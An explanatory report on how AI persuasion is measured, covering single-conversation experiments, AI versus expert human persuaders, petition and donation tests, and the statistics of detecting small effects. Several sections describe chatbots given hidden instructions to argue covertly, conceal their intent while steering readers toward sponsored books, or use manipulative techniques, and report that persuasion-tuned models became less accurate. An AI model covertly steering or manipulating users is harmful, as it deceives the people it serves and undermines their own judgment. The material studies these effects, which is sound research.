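# Measuring AI persuasion at scale: personalization and repeated exposure

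## Persuasion, exposure and how an effect is measured

AI persuasion is a change in people's attitudes, beliefs or behavior caused by communication from an artificial intelligence system. Most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments in which volunteers have one conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for a position, then immediately state their own opinion on that position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

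Someone who has ten conversations a week with the same AI assistant will have had more than 500 by the end of a year, and the assistant may keep a record of all of them. ChatGPT has drawn on users' past conversations since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A later OpenAI announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that condenses many conversations into a summary of the user and updates it over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users also sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

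A study of one short conversation does not measure how months of contact would affect the same person's opinions. It also does not measure how often the assistant would get to make its case in everyday use, since ordinary users, unlike study participants, are not paid to discuss politics with it.

### What counts as persuasion

Definitions of persuasion often describe an attempt. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), for example, defines it as a deliberate attempt to influence others through communication. Measuring persuasion requires defining it by its result, as a change in attitude, belief or behavior caused by a communication. By this definition, even a skillful argument counts as zero persuasion if it changes nobody's attitude, belief or behavior.

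Supporting a rent cap is an attitude, thinking that rent caps reduce building is a belief, and signing a petition for a cap is behavior. Most experiments measure attitudes, because a survey question costs little, but some measure behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) had a chatbot urge people to sign real UK petitions and compared them with people who had chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Asking people how persuasive a message seems to them is a weaker method. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) warns against it, because such ratings rarely track the change in opinion that a message produces.

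*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by the means used. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The size of an effect doesn't show which of the two produced it, because false claims and true ones can shift an opinion by the same amount. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts manipulative cues in the chatbot's messages separately, and calls its outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may reflect both kinds of influence.

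An exposure is one occasion on which a person encounters persuasive content. It can be a nine-minute debate or a passing remark in a chat about something else, so a count of exposures means little without a description of what each one contained. Frequency is the number of exposures a person receives in a given period. Personalization means adapting what the system says to information about the individual that the system holds or infers. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of this information: a questionnaire completed beforehand and summaries of the person's earlier conversations. Only the summaries grow with use, so frequency and personalization tend to rise together in a deployed assistant with a memory. A researcher who wants to know which of them changed someone's mind has to design the study to separate their effects.

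### How two groups yield an effect

Suppose a city is considering free buses, and researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for the idea. They recruit 1,000 residents and randomly assign 500 to a treatment group and 500 to a control group. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that argues for free buses, and the control group talks with the same chatbot about gardening. Afterwards, everyone rates their support for free buses from 0 to 100. The treatment group averages 56 and the control group 50. The difference in means, 6 points, is the estimated effect of the conversation.

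Random assignment justifies calling the 6-point difference an effect. If the residents had picked their own topic, regular bus riders might have chosen the conversation about buses more often, and the 6 points would have combined the chatbot's influence with a difference that existed beforehand. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, and statisticians can calculate how large those tend to be.

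The standard error expresses that chance variation: roughly, how far an estimate typically lands from the true effect through the luck of the draw. It depends on the number of people and on how much their ratings vary. Let the standard deviation (SD), the typical distance between one person's rating and the group's average, be 25 points in both groups. Then

standard error = √(25²/500 + 25²/500) ≈ 1.6 points.

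A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from 2.9 to 9.1 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with new residents, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true effect. This interval does not include zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. With only 50 people in each group, the standard error would be 5 points, and the interval for the same 6-point difference would run from −3.8 to 15.8. The researchers could not then rule out that the conversation had no effect. Such an experiment has low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect.

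An average doesn't show whose views changed. A mean change of 6 points could come from everyone shifting by 6, or from one person in ten shifting by 60 while the rest did not change.

The size of an effect also depends on the comparison group, which varies between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues compare their treatment group with people who had no persuasive conversation. In the manipulation study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, the control group read information cards that favored one side, so the measured effect is what the chatbot adds beyond one-sided reading. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues pools seven studies that compared AI persuaders with human ones, and its overall effect is 0.02 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This means that AI and humans persuaded about equally well, not that AI failed to persuade.

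### One result in several units

The bus experiment produced an effect of 6 percentage points on a 0–100 opinion scale. Dividing by the standard deviation of 25 gives 0.24 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.36. The researchers could also count everyone who rated free buses above 50 as a supporter. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about 50% of the control group and 59% of the treatment group are supporters, a gain of about 9 percentage points. "Percentage points" can therefore refer to the change in the average rating or in the share of supporters, and headlines often omit which one is meant.

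The same effect can look larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot argue openly, in one conversation, against people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Opinion moved by 0.36 SD. The same change was 0.49 points on a five-point agreement scale, and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. In an experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.363 points on a five-point scale, which should be compared with the 0.49 points rather than the 0.36 SD.

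Standard deviations solve part of this problem. They put results from five-point, seven-point and 101-point scales on a common scale, which is why meta-analyses use them. But the size of the unit depends on how much the participants disagreed with each other to begin with. If the residents' ratings of free buses had varied less, with a standard deviation of 15, the same 6-point change would have been 0.40 SD.

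### Five quantities that determine influence in deployment

Once an AI system is in public use, how far it moves a population's opinions depends only partly on the effect of a single conversation.

| Quantity | What it describes | In a single-exposure test |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | How many people meet the persuasive content at least once | Researchers fix it: nearly everyone in the treatment group |
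| Frequency | How many exposures each of those people receives in a given period | Researchers fix it at one |
| Effect per exposure | How much one exposure changes the outcome | Measured |
| Gain from personalization | How much more the content achieves when it draws on information about the individual | Unknown, unless some participants get a personalized version |
| Persistence | How much of the change survives over time | Unknown, unless researchers ask again later |

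A single-exposure test is an experiment that gives each participant one persuasive message or conversation and measures the effect soon after. In its basic form, it measures only one quantity in the table, the effect per exposure, but researchers can extend it. Hackenburg and colleagues ran some conversations with personal information and some without, and followed up with participants after a month. Chen and colleagues followed up after five weeks, when the chatbot's effect on immigration attitudes had dropped from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, a little over half its original size.

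Researchers set reach and frequency themselves, so a follow-up survey can't show what either would be outside the study. The effect per exposure they measure is also usually that of a first exposure. A tenth conversation about free buses might persuade a resident as much as the first did, or the resident might have heard all the arguments by then. Multiplying the effect of a first conversation by the number of conversations assumes that each one adds as much as the first. A full estimate for a population needs a formula in which the effect can change from one exposure to the next.

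### Why a single test can err in either direction

Velez and colleagues give two good reasons to think that one conversation understates what a deployed assistant could do. Participants in a survey experiment talk with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas people know their own assistant, may trust it, and get answers that build on what they told it before. An assistant could also return to a subject over weeks. El-Sayed and colleagues add that long interactions allow persuasion in small steps, some of them too small to notice. In the bus example, ten conversations that each added 2 lasting points would move a resident by 20 points, more than three times the effect in the test, even though a test of any one of them would have found only a small effect.

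Survey experiments can overstate how much a chatbot would persuade people in everyday life, because they guarantee it attention. Chen and colleagues borrow from the political scientist John Zaller the idea that a person must receive a message before they can accept it. A survey experiment ensures that people receive the message by paying them to take part in the conversation, so it measures only whether they accept it. Outside the survey, a chatbot competes with everything else people could be doing. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation with a political chatbot, 8,253 people saw the advertisement, and it led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, fewer than one for every hundred people who saw it.

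People may also pay little attention to a message that does reach them. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was about 14%, and individual answers ranged from 1% to 60%. These are guesses about video from a small panel, and their wide spread is as important as the median. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results, since people may not choose to sustain the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuaded best. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

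Velez and colleagues compared the two kinds of measurement in one group of people. For eight weeks, some participants used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Their opinions moved by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation, and 40% of them never encountered the subject. The conventional test would therefore have badly overstated the influence of covert persuasion slipped into conversations about other subjects. However, the covert messages were both rarer than a survey conversation and much shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income against 212 in the open conversation, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. If an assistant's users willingly returned to the same argument week after week, the conventional test's errors from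 omitting repetition and tailoring could still outweigh its error from guaranteeing attention.

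## How AI persuasion is usually tested: one conversation, measured at once

Researchers usually run a single-exposure test online, in one sitting, with volunteers from a survey platform such as Prolific. Scales and wording differ between teams, but the order of events varies little. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version in detail.

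### The steps of a test

Each participant begins by rating a policy position. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten positions in UK politics and averaged the answers to three questions about each, all on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. In the persuasive conversation, the model follows instructions from the researchers that the participant doesn't see, which specify the position to argue for and sometimes a technique, such as supplying plenty of facts. In the neutral conversation, the model chats about something unrelated to politics. A neutral chat, unlike no task at all, gives both groups the same few minutes of typing to a machine, so the persuasive content is the main difference between them.

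The conversation has two to ten turns, where a turn is one message from the participant and the reply to it. Participants may stop after the second turn, but the persuasive conversations in these experiments lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then answer the same three questions again.

To estimate the effect, analysts compare the groups' second ratings while taking the first ones into account. In its simplest form, the calculation fits this equation to the data:

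second rating = constant + b × first rating + effect × treated

Here "treated" is 1 for people in the treatment group and 0 for those in the control group. In the free-bus example, suppose the treatment group started out 2 points more favorable than the control group, and each point of initial support was associated with 0.9 points of later support. The head start would then account for 1.8 of the 6 points between the groups at the end, leaving an adjusted effect of 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' equation also adjusts for the issue discussed, the number of conversations the participant has already had, and differences among individual persuaders and among participants.

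Even a well-run test has two problems. First, some people quit before giving their second rating. In these experiments, 3.5% to 5% did, and in two of the four, more people quit after being matched with a human than with an AI, which could distort the comparison. The researchers calculated how far the missing ratings could change the result, and AI remained more persuasive. Second, participants may change their ratings out of politeness, because someone who has rated a policy, heard a case for it and been asked the same question again can guess what answer the researchers expect. Giving the control group a neutral conversation does not correct for this, because that group has no expected answer to guess. Follow-up surveys months later still found a small effect, so politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

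### Opinions on policies and candidates

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared reading a message written by an AI model with having a conversation with it. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points toward its position, and a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers 6.9 points and the conversation moved people 3.6 points further. The messages therefore had about two thirds of the effect of the conversations, although reading 200 words takes about a minute and the conversations averaged nine minutes.

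The same experiments tested 19 models on 707 issues to find out what makes a model persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were apparently the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training for persuasion directly, using 56,283 conversations to teach a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models but only 0.6 points to that of commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

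Instructions also made a difference. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for the bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and shared experience, both did worse than the bare instruction, despite their good reputation among human campaigners. Personalization added less than a point. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports the team's estimate that a model with all these advantages would have an effect of 16 points on average, and 26 among people who initially disagreed.

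Chatbots moved support for presidential candidates much less. Vargiu and Nai describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and the effect was larger among opponents. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, a subject on which voters probably had less firm opinions than they had about Trump. Lin and colleagues ran further experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and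 Poland, and Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that voters in all three countries moved toward the candidate they liked less. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

Comparing a chatbot with advertisements from other experiments is risky because the participants and surveys differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore tested both in the same experiment. It was the larger of two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. Some people watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the proposal with one of four chatbots. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on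 average. A second comparison, on the minimum wage, is weaker evidence because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead took an estimate from an earlier experiment and reweighted it to fit the new participants. The estimated effect was 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In both comparisons, people also spent far longer with the chatbots, with a median of seven turns and 614 words of argument, so the results show a larger effect per exposure but not necessarily per minute of attention.

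In the second experiment, every chatbot argued against the participant's view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the share of supporters by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error overlap, but the models ranked in the same order on both issues.

### AI against expert humans

A chatbot may be more persuasive than a video but less persuasive than a skilled person who can answer back. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues paired participants with either an AI or a human persuader for a live text conversation, without telling them which. They paid the human persuaders well and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them included four world champions, who voted with their fellow debaters on which positions everyone would argue and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

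| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters used a tool to review their own conversations. It showed how far each conversation had shifted the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's.

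Speed and message length mattered a great deal. The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and delay, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The platform also slowed the humans down by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written answers out of the human conversations but removed shortcuts that a campaign worker would have. Canvassers also normally talk rather than type. The experiment shows that AI is better at live written argument between strangers, but not how it would compare with a person at the door.

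### Is it the number of facts?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In their 2025 experiments, prompts that led models to make more claims also tended to persuade better, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.76, though with only eight prompts its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99. In the later experiments, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the human limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. Group averages smooth out most of the differences between people, so this doesn't mean that counting claims would predict how any one participant responds.

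True claims had no special advantage. Counting only the accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than counting all claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. In the 2025 experiments, the training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

It is less certain that the claims themselves persuade people. Limiting the AI reduced its words, speed and claims at the same time. The number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words, but this is only a correlation, because nobody randomized the number of claims separately. Chen and colleagues also tried the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best in 2025 and found no overall benefit. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points but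 nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. When they had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations, the use of named sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people were persuaded. Calls to action were associated with the largest changes, although a chatbot may suggest action more often to someone who is already being persuaded.

When Lin and colleagues forbade their model to use facts, it became less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make the model worse at conversation generally. Claim density strongly predicts persuasion in the British experiments, but the American results suggest that this relationship depends on the model.

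### Signing, giving and buying

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two petition experiments in which a signature counted only if participants entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with a chatbot raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The effects on donations were smaller. In the first experiment, participants donated an extra 4.9% of their bonus payment to the organization behind the petition.

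The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model mix all the techniques had the largest, at 23.7 points. The low correlation is uncertain because the eight strategies differed little in their effect on signing, and a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect. The mismatch may have arisen because opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An attitude test would largely miss the chatbot's effect on those supporters.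 A further check suggested that this split did not arise simply because supporters were already near the top of the opinion scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues ended their contest between humans and AI with a donation test. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference is large in relative terms, but participants could give away at most £1.

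*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured persuasion by what people chose instead of using an opinion scale. The researchers had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would pick a sponsored one by chance. With a search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a reliable increase. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did.

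Telling people in advance and labeling the books "Sponsored" reduced that figure only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias. Much of the steering came from neglecting the other books, and sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot attached caveats to the others or described them flatly. Participants had little reason to resist because the book was free, and the researchers leave open whether the same would happen with electronics or financial products.

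### What developers and regulators ask for

Google DeepMind has made experiments with human participants part of its safety testing. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) still called the threshold "exploratory" in March 2026. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists manipulation beside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction as a form of misuse. It also introduces lower warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation. Google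 assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release and reassesses later versions only if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the original safety case.

The experiments behind this policy follow the standard procedure. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated a belief, chatted with the model for at least five turns, rated the belief again, and then decided whether to commit money in line with their view. One version of the model was instructed to use manipulative techniques, while another was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. The model could change beliefs and behavior, but results differed between countries and topics, and the number of manipulative techniques it used did not consistently predict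 its success. A developer therefore can't replace human participants by searching transcripts for manipulative phrases.

OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it judges whether models are safe to release. The first version listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in August 2026, tracks three areas and omits persuasion. By the time of the change, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company's recent models had already reached a "medium" rating for persuasion. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company may now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI instead deals with it through written rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning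 or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures requires an estimate of how far a model can move opinions, but investigations have one advantage over a laboratory test because they can detect a campaign that contacts the same people repeatedly.

Akbulut and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta have also mentioned manipulation or related risks in documents about their models. But mentioning a risk does not commit a company to any particular experiment.

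Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities when these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. This standard is hard to test because researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in order to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues instead measure small, low-stakes changes in belief and behavior as a sign of what might happen at scale. Neither Article 5 nor Google's definition of its threshold specifies how many conversations it may take to produce the harm. A model that caused harm over 50 conversations could fall under both, but DeepMind's published studies give each participant only one conversation.

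### What the researchers decide in advance

Participants are paid to start the conversation. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, they earned the full fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so payment doesn't fully explain why they kept talking. But these people had signed up to take surveys and had already opened the chat. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found little difference between strategies and suggests, on that basis, that the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all.

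Researchers also pick the topic, and the size of the effect they measure depends heavily on that choice. Lin and colleagues used much the same kind of conversation for Harris and Trump as for psychedelic drugs, but the effects differed severalfold. In ordinary use, users usually choose the topic. Someone who never brings up the minimum wage gives an assistant few chances to argue about it, while someone who asks about it may be unusually open to an answer or unusually set in their views.

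Participants in these studies have no prior relationship with the chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. The AI outperformed unfamiliar debaters, but it might not outperform a friend or a family doctor.

Finally, each test gives a person only one session on a subject. Many participants in the contest between AI and humans took part several times, but within each experiment they discussed a different issue each time, so they got used to the format but didn't hear the same case again. Salvi and colleagues note the same gap in their shopping experiment. A customer who keeps using a chatbot might trust its recommendations more each time, or might notice that something is wrong after buying several disappointing books.

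## Why small effects are hard to detect

A study with a few hundred volunteers can detect the effect of a conversation that moves opinion by ten points. The average effect of an AI system on everyone who uses it is probably much smaller, because many users never encounter the message and others pay it little attention. Advertisers have had trouble measuring small effects for years, and their experiments show how many people it takes.

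### Large experiments with vague results

In a lift study, an advertiser withholds an advertisement from a random subset of the people eligible to see it and compares their purchases with everyone else's. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports 25 such experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. The campaigns cost $2.8 million altogether, and most reached millions of customers. Yet the median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment, which is a campaign's profit as a percentage of its cost, was more than 100 percentage points wide. A firm whose interval runs from −40% to 60% can't tell whether its campaign made or lost money.

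Small changes in sales are hard to detect because sales vary so much from one customer to the next. In a typical week, most customers buy nothing from a particular store and a few spend a great deal, so the standard deviation of sales was usually about ten times the average. An advertisement costs only pennies per person, so it can pay for itself with a change in sales that is tiny and hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between customers.

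Lewis and Rao's 2013 working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, illustrates the problem with a campaign built from typical figures in retail experiments. The retailer spends 14 cents per customer on advertising. Over two weeks, customers spend an average of $7 each, with a standard deviation of $75, and half of that spending is gross profit. Suppose the campaign raises sales by 5%, or 35 cents per customer. The retailer then earns an extra 17.5 cents of gross profit per customer, a 25% return on the advertising. But 35 cents is less than 0.005 standard deviations, and the campaign would explain only about five millionths of the variation in sales.

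With a million customers in each group, the standard error is

$75 × √(2/1,000,000) ≈ 10.6 cents.

The true effect is then 3.3 standard errors from zero, so the retailer would very probably learn that the campaign had done something, but not whether it was worth the money. If the estimate were exactly 35 cents, the 95% interval would run from 14 to 56 cents, a return of between −49% and 99%. With 100,000 customers in each group, the effect is only about one standard error from zero. Lewis and Rao calculate that the retailer would then miss it 74% of the time, even if it tested only for an increase.

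This campaign has to raise sales by 28 cents to break even. To show that it made a profit, an experiment must distinguish 35 cents from 28. That difference is one fifth of the whole effect, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people as detecting the effect itself. Of the 25 experiments on real campaigns, ten had enough data to reliably distinguish breaking even from having no effect. Only three had enough to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none had enough to distinguish a 10% return from breaking even.

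Lewis and Rao imagine a firm that could randomize a Super Bowl advertisement viewer by viewer, with 50 million people in the treatment group. They estimate that a firm needs annual revenue of more than $2.08 billion to afford the advertisement, but that a firm with a 50% gross margin needs revenue of less than $1.73 billion to distinguish a 5% return from zero, because a larger firm's sales fluctuate too much in absolute terms. No firm with that margin could therefore both afford the advertisement and detect a 5% return.

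Small effects have also been hard to detect in later experiments. *Close Enough?* (2022) examines 1,673 advertising experiments and finds that a quarter of them had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% increase in the outcome, which is twice the increase in the retailer's campaign.

Opinion ratings vary much less than sales relative to their average. In the free-bus example, the standard deviation was half the control group's average rating, while for sales it was ten times the average. Persuasion researchers therefore need far fewer people, but they calculate the number in the same way.

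### How many people a study needs

By the usual convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate will fall short about half the time, so the study has 50% power. Gelman and Carlin (2014) point out in *Beyond Power Calculations* that for 80% power, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero.

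Consider an experiment with two equal arms, as researchers call the groups, of n people each. Measured in standard deviations of the outcome, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2/n). Earlier measurements can reduce it. If they explain a share R² of the variation in the outcome, the standard error falls to √(2(1 − R²)/n). Setting the effect, d, equal to 2.8 of these standard errors and solving for n gives

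n per arm = 2 × (2.8/d)² × (1 − R²).

| Comparison | Effect (SD) | People per arm, R² = 0 | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One open conversation and a neutral chat | 0.36 | 120 | 60 | 24 |
| A personalized message and a generic one, if personalization adds a fifth | 0.072 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 |
| Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant and with an ordinary one | 0.034 | 13,600 | 6,800 | 2,700 |
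| The retailer's campaign and no campaign | 0.00467 | 720,000 | 360,000 | 144,000 |

The open and covert effects in the table come from Velez and colleagues. The number of people needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect, and one a tenth as large takes 100 times as many.

The effect in the formula is an average over everyone in the treatment group, including people the message never reached, so even a very persuasive message can be hard to study if it reaches few of them. Suppose a chatbot's argument moves the people who encounter it by 0.36 SD, but only one in ten people in the treatment group encounters it. The average effect is then 0.036 SD, and detecting it takes about 12,100 people per arm instead of 120.

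Researchers with a fixed budget often use the minimum detectable effect to judge what they can learn with it. This is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. At 80% power, it equals 2.8 standard errors. The free-bus experiment, with 500 residents in each group and no adjustment for earlier opinions, has a minimum detectable effect of 4.4 points. With 50 in each group, it is 14 points. Smaller estimates can still be significant. With 500 in each group, any estimate above 3.1 points is significant, but if the true effect were 3.1 points, the study would miss it about half the time.

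### Comparing one message with another

Suppose a generic argument moves opinion by 0.36 SD and a personalized version moves it 20% more, by 0.432 SD. A study needs at most about 120 people per arm to show that either version works, but about 3,000 per arm to show that the personalized version works better. This is because the difference is only 0.072 SD, while opinions vary as much among people who heard an argument as among people who didn't. If personalization added 10% instead of 20%, the study would need about 12,000 people per arm.

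To find out which of two messages is more persuasive, researchers have to compare them directly, even if only one differs significantly from a control group. With 120 people per arm, the standard error of each estimated effect is 0.13 SD, so an estimate of 0.30 SD for a personalized message would be significant and an estimate of 0.23 SD for a generic one would not. But the difference between the two is 0.07 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.32, so the generic message could easily be the better one. The ranking of the four chatbots that Chen, Kalla and Le tested is similarly uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

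Testing whether personalization works better on some people than on others requires even more participants. Suppose half the participants are under 40, and researchers want to know whether younger people respond more to a personalized message. They must estimate the gain from personalization separately in each half and subtract one estimate from the other, which doubles the standard error. If the difference between the age groups is also half as large as the average gain, the study needs 16 times as many people, or about 48,000 per arm in this example. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains this rule in detail.

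### What small studies get wrong

A study too small to reliably detect an effect will usually produce no significant result, and readers may conclude that there was no effect. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) describes an experiment with nearly 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer. Customers assigned to the advertising bought almost 5% more, enough to earn the retailer nearly twice what it had spent on the campaign, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the campaign had only broken even, the experiment would have had a 21% chance of detecting any effect.

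The confidence interval is more informative than whether the result is statistically significant. An interval from −0.01 to 0.03 SD shows that any effect is very small. An interval from −0.25 to 0.29 SD also includes zero, but the message could still be nearly as persuasive as an open conversation with a chatbot.

When a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate is usually too large. Suppose researchers expect an effect of 0.36 SD and recruit 120 people per arm, but the true effect is 0.034 SD. An estimate will be significant only if it is beyond 0.25 SD in either direction, which is at least seven times the true effect. The study has about a 6% chance of producing such an estimate. Significant estimates will average about 0.30 SD in size, nine times the true effect, and nearly a quarter of them will point in the wrong direction. Because 0.30 is close to the expected 0.36, researchers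 who got it might well report that it confirmed their expectations.

Gelman and Carlin call this average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. At 80% power it is only 1.12, which hardly matters. Exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below about 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem below about 10%.

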